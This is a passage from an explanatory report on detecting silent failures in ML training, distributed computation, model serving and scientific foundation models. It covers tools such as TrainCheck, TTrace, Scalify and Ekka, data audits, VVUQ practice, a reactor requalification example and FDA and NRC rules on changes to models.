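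TrainCheck also helped to find six previously unknown bugs, three of which developers had fixed by the time the paper appeared. In these cases, users had already reported that something was wrong, and the tool helped to find the reason. One user's optimiser was updating an old set of weights that the model no longer used.

On 63 programs without known bugs, the false-alarm rate was below 2% if TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six similar programs. Rules from a different type of program mostly produced about as many false alarms or fewer, because many of them did not apply. The rate rose only for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, from 0.65% to 2.62%. A single report can still contain many irrelevant alarms. In the case of the unused weights, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant rules required a dropout rate of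 0.5 because the example program had used that value. The checks usually slowed training by less than 2% on realistic workloads.

TrainCheck missed a program that stopped training too early because it miscalculated the number of steps, and another that saved a corrupted checkpoint. It cannot check compiler-optimised code or code written in languages other than Python. Its fingerprints show whether two sets of weights are equal but not how far apart they are, so it cannot track a gradual numerical problem. It also needs examples that use the same features as the program it is checking. Only one of 15 DeepSpeed tutorials trained a mixture-of-experts model, so a random choice of tutorials would probably provide no rules for such models.

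Some rules need no example run because they follow from how a model should work. *torchtest2* applies 18 such checks to a single batch. For instance, a classifier that has learned nothing should give each of $C$ classes about the same probability, so its loss should be close to $\ln C$, or 2.30 for ten classes. Another check replaces one input in a batch and tests whether the outputs for the others stay the same. This check found a real bug in GCViT, an image model in a popular library. On 191 models not used in its development, the tool detected 78% of artificial bugs, usually in about a second per model, while monitoring the training run detected 48%. But these bugs were inside the model, and most silent training errors arise elsewhere.

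### Comparing a distributed run with a simple one

The code that divides a model among many chips is complicated, so *TTrace* checks it against a much simpler version that runs on one chip. The main difficulty is that even a correct distributed version gives slightly different results, because it adds numbers in a different order.

To find out how much difference to expect, TTrace runs the reference twice. In the second run, it changes the inputs by about the size of one rounding error and records how far the results move in every layer. It then runs the distributed version for one training step with the same starting weights and data, puts the pieces from the different chips back together, and compares them with the reference. For results $A$ from the reference and $B$ from the distributed version, the relative error is

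$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

In the examples with measured errors, bugs produced errors around 100 times the rounding unit of bf16, while errors in correct code stayed close to that unit. To locate a bug, TTrace gives each part the same inputs in both versions, so that an error in one part can't spread to the next.

One of the bugs selected the wrong entries from the embedding table. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers and shrank as later, correct layers processed it, which may explain why the loss differed so little.

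The reference has to fit on one chip, so developers of large models have to test a smaller version. Testing a single step also can't reveal faults that develop later, and would probably have missed the race condition at ByteDance, which was triggered only by rare combinations of tokens.

Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, avoid the size limit by comparing the calculations as formulas, without running them. Their tool, Scalify, starts with the sequence of operations in the single-chip and distributed versions. It rewrites both with rules that preserve the result, such as

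$$\begin{pmatrix} A_1 & A_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \end{pmatrix} = A_1B_1 + A_2B_2,$$

which allows two chips to compute one product each and add the results. If the rewriting shows that the final outputs are equal, the distributed version is correct for all inputs, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, Scalify points to the operations where the two versions stop matching.

Scalify checked a model with 405 billion parameters within minutes on an ordinary machine. It detected 17 of 19 reproduced bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. In one typical bug, a program put numbers into a table of the right shape but in the wrong order. Scalify can raise a false alarm if it lacks the rule needed to match two correct versions. It also cannot detect numerical errors or faulty chips, because it does not examine the numbers a chip produces.

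### Finding a fault in a serving program

*Ekka* does a similar comparison on finished models, checking a serving program that gives poor answers, such as vLLM, against a slower program that developers trust, usually Hugging Face's Transformers library. The two programs organise the same model differently. For example, vLLM combines three attention operations that Transformers keeps separate. Ekka therefore uses a language model to match the corresponding parts and write code that converts their outputs to the same form.

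It then calculates an error ratio for each part:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert}$$

$X_T$ is the suspect program's output and $X_R$ the trusted program's, both in low precision. $Y_R$ is the trusted program's output in fp32. The ratio is the suspect program's error divided by the trusted program's rounding error, both measured against $Y_R$. If the trusted program's error is 0.02, a suspect error of 0.022 gives a ratio of 1.1, which is normal, while an error of 0.2 gives a ratio of 10. In tests, 99% of correct parts had ratios below about 1.4, while faulty parts had ratios from 3 to more than 1,000. Ekka searches for the earliest part after which the ratio stays above 1.5.

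On the 17 known bugs, Ekka's first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time and cost about $30 per case. Each diagnosis could name three suspected parts, and counted as correct if the faulty one was among them. Two general-purpose programming agents did much worse on the same cases. Ekka also diagnosed four open bug reports, and the developers confirmed its findings.

Ekka is useful only after someone has noticed bad answers and can supply prompts that reproduce them. Its developers consider it less suitable for diagnosing faulty chips and bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests. It also would not have explained Anthropic's misrouting, because the fault was in the choice of server.

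### Reference inputs and physical laws

Scientific models usually produce numbers, which makes a simpler test possible. A team can store the model's outputs for a fixed set of inputs, then rerun those inputs after every software or hardware change and compare the results. The team doesn't need to know the right answers, because the test only detects changes.

Such a test can be much smaller than a benchmark. If a fault changes a share $q$ of outputs, the chance that $m$ randomly chosen inputs include at least one affected case is

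$$1 - (1-q)^m.$$

If a fault affects $q = 0.8\%$ of inputs, a test set of 373 random inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Detecting the same fault by comparing two separate accuracy scores would take 62,000 questions. The smaller test works only if healthy outputs are repeatable, or vary so little that the fault stands out, and if the test inputs are processed the same way as ordinary requests. Random selection is not always best, because it can miss faults confined to rare inputs. In a chemistry model, for example, a test set without iodine would miss a fault that affects only iodine compounds, so a team should deliberately include rare elements, unusually large molecules and different batch sizes.

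If the old version of a model was wrong, a test against its stored outputs will accept the same wrong answer and flag a repair as a fault. Physical laws provide a check that does not depend on an earlier version. Kuryla and colleagues, for example, checked whether the forces on an isolated molecule add up to zero, as they must. Rotating the molecule must also leave its energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. A weather model should neither create nor destroy air during a forecast. A model trained on data may break such laws slightly even when it works well, so a team may have to compare the size of the violation with that of a version known to work.

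Physical laws can also expose mistakes in units. A force is the negative slope of the energy, so a team can move an atom by a small distance $h$ in each direction and calculate

$$F \approx -\frac{E(r+h) - E(r-h)}{2h}.$$

Suppose moving an atom by 0.01 ångström one way gives an energy of 4.998 electronvolts, and moving it the same distance the other way gives 5.002. The force should be 0.2 electronvolts per ångström. If the data set lists 0.0039, someone probably forgot to convert the forces from hartrees per bohr, another common unit, which is about 51 times larger. This check is less useful for a model that calculates its forces from the slope of its own energies, because the two will agree even if the energies are wrong.

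A model's predictions can satisfy a physical law and still be wrong. For example, a model that predicts zero force on every atom passes the net-force test perfectly.

### What a trusted reference cannot reveal

Almost all of these methods compare a model with something people already trust, such as a healthy run, a simpler program, stored outputs or a law. The replay and checksum methods for faulty chips use a healthy chip or a rule of algebra as the reference. These comparisons miss any fault that the reference shares. For example, several training frameworks averaged the loss wrongly in the same way, so comparing two of them would not have exposed the mistake.

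The training data cause a bigger problem, because the reference normally uses the same data. A model trained on vaccine misinformation can satisfy every training invariant, give matching results on one chip and on hundreds, and run without errors in vLLM, because the software works correctly. Other tests are needed to check the data.

### Testing on a source left out of training

One such test uses data from a hospital, laboratory or computer program that was left out of training entirely. In the two-hospital example, images from a third hospital could expose the colour rule. If half of that hospital's images showed cancer and all had the same tint, the rule would give them all the same diagnosis, and its accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%.

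By the formula for separate samples, about 17 images from each source would be enough to detect such a large fall, provided the images came from different patients.

If the third hospital also used the purple stain and 90% of its images showed cancer, the colour rule would score 90% again and the test would miss it. The test works best if the new source has a balanced mix of answers or a different link between source and answer. Sicker patients or blurred images can also lower the score on a new source, so a drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish the cause.

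Foundation models make it harder to keep test data separate from training data. A hospital's public images may have been in the pretraining data even if the team left them out of fine-tuning. Users can exclude such images from the test, as Grisi and colleagues did with TCGA, only if the developer has disclosed the training sources.

Weather models can be tested on a future version of their input data, as ECMWF did when it ran five AI models on its upgraded analysis. The models' scores on old data could not have shown which of them would get worse.

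### Auditing the training records

An auditor can also check the data directly by drawing records at random and comparing each with its original source, such as a laboratory report or a scanned article. As with reference inputs, the auditor needs about $3/q$ records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, where $q$ is the share of records that are bad.

| Share of bad records | Records to check |
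|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The bottom row corresponds roughly to the share of false text in the vaccine experiment. Checking 300,000 documents by hand would be far too expensive for most teams and would most likely find only a few bad ones. A clean sample also proves little about a very large corpus. If 300 random documents from the 3.15 billion selected for Olmo 3 contained no errors, up to about 1% of the corpus, or 31 million documents, could still contain errors.

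Random audits are more useful for finding common faults, especially if the auditor samples each source separately. A source that makes up 1% of a data set would contribute only about three records to a random sample of 300. If every record from that source had the wrong units, an auditor could find the problem by carefully checking just one of them. Programs can check every record for simpler faults, such as impossible values, missing table cells or forces that don't add up to zero.

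To find rare but dangerous errors, an auditor can search the corpus by topic instead. If only ten pages mention a certain drug and four of them give the wrong dose, a pharmacist can find those four by reading all ten in an afternoon. The auditor first has to decide which drugs to check, and the search has to include other names for them. This method also requires access to the corpus, which most developers do not provide. Without access, outsiders can only question the finished model about the drug and compare its answers with a reliable medical source.

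## Records, tolerances and requalification in high-stakes science

Engineers who simulate reactors, aircraft and climates have spent decades working out when to trust a simulation's results. Their methods are called verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ), and most proposals for controlling silent failures in scientific foundation models start from them.

### How engineers test a simulation code

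Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that those equations are right for the purpose, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction may be from the truth.

One common verification test uses a problem with a known exact solution. The program divides space into small cells of width $h$, and theory predicts how the error should shrink as the cells do:

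$$\text{error} \approx C h^p$$

For a method with $p = 2$, halving the cell width should divide the error by four. If the error only halves, the code probably has a bug, even if its answers look plausible.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the whole process with the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Modellers first run the program on simple problems with known solutions. They then calibrate the model by adjusting the unknown friction under the ice until the model matches measured ice speeds. To validate it, they predict how fast the grounding line, where the glacier begins to float, moved in the first decade of this century. They forecast the glacier's mass in 2100 only after these steps. The physics usually becomes more complex and the data scarcer with each step, so success at one step doesn't guarantee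 success at the next.

### Why the methods do not carry over directly

The National Academies committee concluded that these traditional methods do not "map directly onto" foundation models, and that foundation models have no equivalent. A simulation code starts from equations such as the conservation of energy, so testers know what a correct program should compute. A neural network learns its formula from data, and no theory gives a value of $p$ for it. Doubling the number of weights might reduce the error by any amount or increase it.

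Validation depends on a stated purpose, but developers train a foundation model before anyone has chosen most of its uses. Uncertainty is also harder to estimate, because nobody can trace an error back through pretraining data of unknown quality.

Jakeman and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the established methods can serve as a foundation, and make 16 recommendations for adapting them. But they concentrate on models that learn or speed up the simulation of physical systems, and these models usually have a clearer purpose than a general foundation model. One of their recommendations is to specify the conditions of use before building the model.

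The two positions overlap, because the committee also wants teams to set acceptance criteria in advance for a specific task and range of conditions. A team can validate a foundation model for a single use, though not for every use. If the model fails in some conditions, the committee would restrict it to the others instead of discarding it. The committee considers foundation models suitable for exploratory research, approximating simulations and giving advice, but would not use them for control, protection or licensing until better standards exist.

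### The committee's proposals

The committee wants every model to have a reproducibility dossier, a record of its data, training seeds, hardware, software and code versions. The data record would include hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not that their contents are right.

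A "determinism budget" would limit how much results may differ between runs on different numbers of machines or with mixed number formats. The committee describes this idea in one sentence and gives no figures, so each team would have to choose its own limit.

The evidence a model needs would depend on its use:

| Use | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Results that repeat across runs and machines, and checks against physical laws |
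| Regulatory decisions | A full dossier, results that stay within stated tolerances, and tested estimates of uncertainty |
| Real-time control | Guaranteed response times on the actual hardware, tests of how the model responds to interventions, and a documented way to fail safely |

Before controlling something like a fusion experiment or a power grid, a model would be tested first with a simulator, then with the real control hardware, and finally in shadow mode, where it receives live data but nobody acts on its outputs. The committee requires the model to meet acceptance criteria in the simulator and hardware tests before full deployment, but mentions none for shadow mode. This looks like an oversight, because only shadow mode tests the model on live inputs.

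The team would have to requalify the model, by testing it against its acceptance criteria again, after any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions. This list doesn't explicitly include a new compiler or type of chip. But the committee also wants results to be repeatable across software and hardware, and the PyTorch compiler bugs show why a compiler update should count as a change.

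### A compiler update in a reactor model

Suppose a team uses a foundation model to predict the highest temperature of the metal tubes around a reactor's fuel. The results will support a regulatory decision, and the temperature must stay below 400 °C. The figures in this example are invented.

The team's dossier might contain the following entries. The table adds the weights and test results to the committee's list.

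| Item | Record | Problem it could help to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Source and hash of every file | A file that changed between two versions |
| Random choices | Seeds for the initial weights and data order | Differences due to chance |
| Weights | Hash of the checkpoint | A wrong or damaged checkpoint |
| Code | Saved version of the training and prediction programs | A new bug |
| Software | Versions of the framework, compiler, libraries and drivers | An update that changed the results |
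| Hardware | Type and number of chips, and number format | Rounding differences or a faulty chip |
| Tests | Outputs for 400 reference inputs and comparisons with 99 experiments | Drift since the model qualified |

To estimate uncertainty, the committee suggests conformal methods, which use a model's past errors. The team compares the model's predictions with 99 experiments that it left out of training, and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. If a new case comes from the same population as these $n$ experiments, the chance that its error is no larger than the $k$th smallest is at least

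$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With $n = 99$ and $k = 95$, this is 95%. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 6 °C. The team uses this as its margin for uncertainty, $u$, and adds a determinism budget, $b$, of 1 °C. It accepts a design only if the predicted temperature $T$ satisfies

$$T + u + b \le 400,$$

so $T$ can be at most 393 °C. A larger budget would let more software updates pass, but would also rule out more designs.

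The team also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing is wrong. It runs the 400 reference inputs several times with the original software, on different numbers of chips, and the predictions never differ by more than 0.02 °C.

The team then tests a new compiler by rerunning the reference inputs, and 396 predictions stay within 0.02 °C of the stored values. The other four, all for very low coolant flow, are 3 °C lower. This change is three times the budget, and it is dangerous because a design previously rejected at 395 °C would now pass at 392 °C. A budget for the average change would miss the problem, since the average is only 0.03 °C. The team keeps the old compiler and looks for the operation that causes the difference.

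Suppose a corrected compiler changes some predictions by up to 0.3 °C. That change is within the budget but 15 times the normal variation, so the team should find out why before it accepts the update. It should also repeat the comparison with the 99 experiments and run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one. If the new version passes, the team records it in the dossier and puts it into use.

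Later updates should be compared with the version that originally qualified, not just with the previous one. Four updates that each raise a prediction by 0.3 °C would pass individually, but together they raise it by 1.2 °C, which exceeds the budget.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has binding rules and a lot of non-binding advice on changes to medical devices.

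| Document | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Device regulations (21 CFR 807.81 and 814.39) | Binding | Manufacturers need a new submission for many changes that affect safety or effectiveness |
| Quality Management System Regulation | Binding, current version in force since February 2026 | Manufacturers must control and document design changes |
| Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding, added in December 2022 | A change needs no new submission if it follows a plan the FDA has authorised |
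| Guidance on change plans for AI devices | Final but non-binding, August 2025 | Recommended contents of a plan |
| Guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime | Non-binding draft, January 2025 | Recommendations on submissions and later management |
| Discussion paper on generative AI | Neither draft nor final guidance, August 2026 | Questions for public comment |

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a manufacturer's plan should list the changes it intends to make to a device, explain how it will test them and what results it will accept, and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance is only advice, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* points out, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan must follow that plan. According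 to the FDA, a deviation would generally put the device in breach of the law, and the agency could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

The law also limits gradual drift. Manufacturers of many devices get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. Similarly, the reactor team compares each update with the version that first qualified.

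FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) could apply to a compiler update to a medical device. It counts every patch and bug fix as a design change, and warns that upgrading an operating system can have unintended effects on other software. When the guidance came out, Healthcare Dive listed infrastructure changes among those that could require a new submission. The manufacturer first has to assess for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

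A device's manufacturer can't assess a change it doesn't know about. If the device sends its questions to another company's language model, that company may update the model or, as Together AI did, redirect requests to a different one, and not every host announces such changes.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks in its August 2026 discussion paper how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates. The possible controls range from keeping internal records to getting FDA authorisation before making a change. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be worthwhile only if the monitoring could detect small declines, which often don't show up in ordinary benchmark scores.

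The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not propose any change in policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned that a formal policy could take months or years. In October, the FDA made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The agency also plans to finalise the January 2025 draft in that period.

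### Nuclear power, weather and energy research

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing in June 2023 whether its existing regulations could cover AI, and published the results in October 2024. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC data scientist called the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt", although the agency was considering more specific requirements.

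The NRC also published a set of principles with Canada and the United Kingdom in September 2024. It planned to report progress on regulation at a workshop in September 2026. The review, the principles and the workshop create no new binding rules, so a nuclear plant that uses AI still has to satisfy the general regulations. According to NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website because of an executive order, so a search for later developments may need both terms.

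Weather centres provide an example of requalification. ECMWF tested AI models on its new analysis before the 2026 upgrade and retrained its own models. These were the centre's own operating decisions. A forecasting service has an advantage over a reactor team because it can soon check each forecast against the actual weather.

The National Academies committee recommended that the Department of Energy lead the development of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) methods for foundation models, and "establish and enforce" standard procedures for training, documenting and reproducing the models. These recommendations are not binding. Argonne, one of the department's laboratories, already requires its training software to match the previous version exactly in a short test run after each code merge. Passing this test doesn't qualify the finished model for any scientific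 use.

### The cost of retesting

The committee acknowledges that verifying a large model often means retraining or revalidating it, which takes a lot of energy and computing. Software also changes too often for a full test after every change. Argonne merged outside changes almost once a day, and no reactor team could repeat its experiments that often.

Most updates don't need new experiments, though. The reactor team can run its 400 reference inputs after every update and repeat the comparison with existing experimental results only before putting a new version into use. It can also keep one version in service for months and test several updates together, but bug fixes and security patches then have to wait.

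Another way to save work is to test parts of a model separately. In some models, one network processes the input and another processes the position at which the user wants a prediction. A team can freeze one network and test the other on problems with known answers. But separate tests would miss faults in how the parts work together, so the team still needs some tests of the whole system.

Alaa and Yu (2024), in *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, want to know how much a model's results depend on its developers' choices, such as how they cleaned the data. Testing this properly means changing those choices and retraining the model, which most users, including hospitals, can't afford. They recommend that developers do as much of this testing as they can afford and tell users what choices they made. Even developers can rarely afford to retrain their largest models, so users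 of those models will probably have to rely on documentation.

Companies also worry about the cost of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful devices and discourage investment. Expensive retesting can also harm safety if it leads a manufacturer to postpone an update that fixes a known fault. Change plans partly address this because the manufacturer and the FDA agree on the tests in advance. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the advice varied widely.

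### Closed weights and secret training data

A laboratory that uses a model only through a company's API can't complete most of the dossier. Alaa and Yu note that companies often update such models continuously, without giving users access to the weights or details of the training data. The National Academies committee warns that closed weights and restricted data often prevent rigorous VVUQ.

One response is to test the complete product. According to the discussion paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the evaluation would cover "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model alone. This makes sense because prompts, serving software and settings all affect the answers. However, such testing can't show whether the test cases were in the secret training data, and the results apply only until the model changes.

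The FDA has also suggested that developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models in a "master file". A device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own submission, with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing this information would not authorise the model for any use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. A master file could help the FDA check where training data came from, but only for models whose developers chose to take part.

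Contracts could require a supplier to keep a version available and announce changes. Covington lists contracts among the safeguards the FDA wants comments on. A team can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which prevents outside changes but often leaves the training data unknown. The committee's criteria for regulatory use include complete records of data and training decisions. A closed model without such records would not meet those criteria, but it could still be useful for exploratory research.

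### Models that repeat the same mistake

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time uses none of its determinism budget. Its dossier can also be complete, because a dossier records how the model produced an answer without verifying that the answer is true.

The committee does not consider repeatability sufficient and also asks for comparisons with experiments and trusted simulations. Repeatability makes these comparisons more useful, because engineers who can reproduce a wrong prediction exactly can change one component at a time until they find the cause. ByteDance's engineers located faulty chips in a similar way.

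Some repeatable errors appear only when someone acts on a prediction. Suppose a reactor's operators increase the coolant flow whenever the power rises. In the plant's records, high flow then coincides with high fuel temperature, and a model could learn that more coolant makes the fuel hotter. It might predict the recorded temperatures very accurately but would give dangerous advice to an operator who asked what would happen if the flow increased.

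The committee therefore recommends testing models on interventions as well as past records. In this case, the team would keep the power constant in a trusted simulator, increase the flow, and check that the model's predicted temperature falls as the simulator's does. The test depends on the simulator being right, so the team also needs some real experiments.

The 6 °C margin in the reactor example holds only if new cases resemble the 99 that the team measured. A reactor with a new type of fuel might differ from those, and the true error could be much larger. For real-time control, the committee wants software that detects unfamiliar inputs and hands control to a certified conventional controller.
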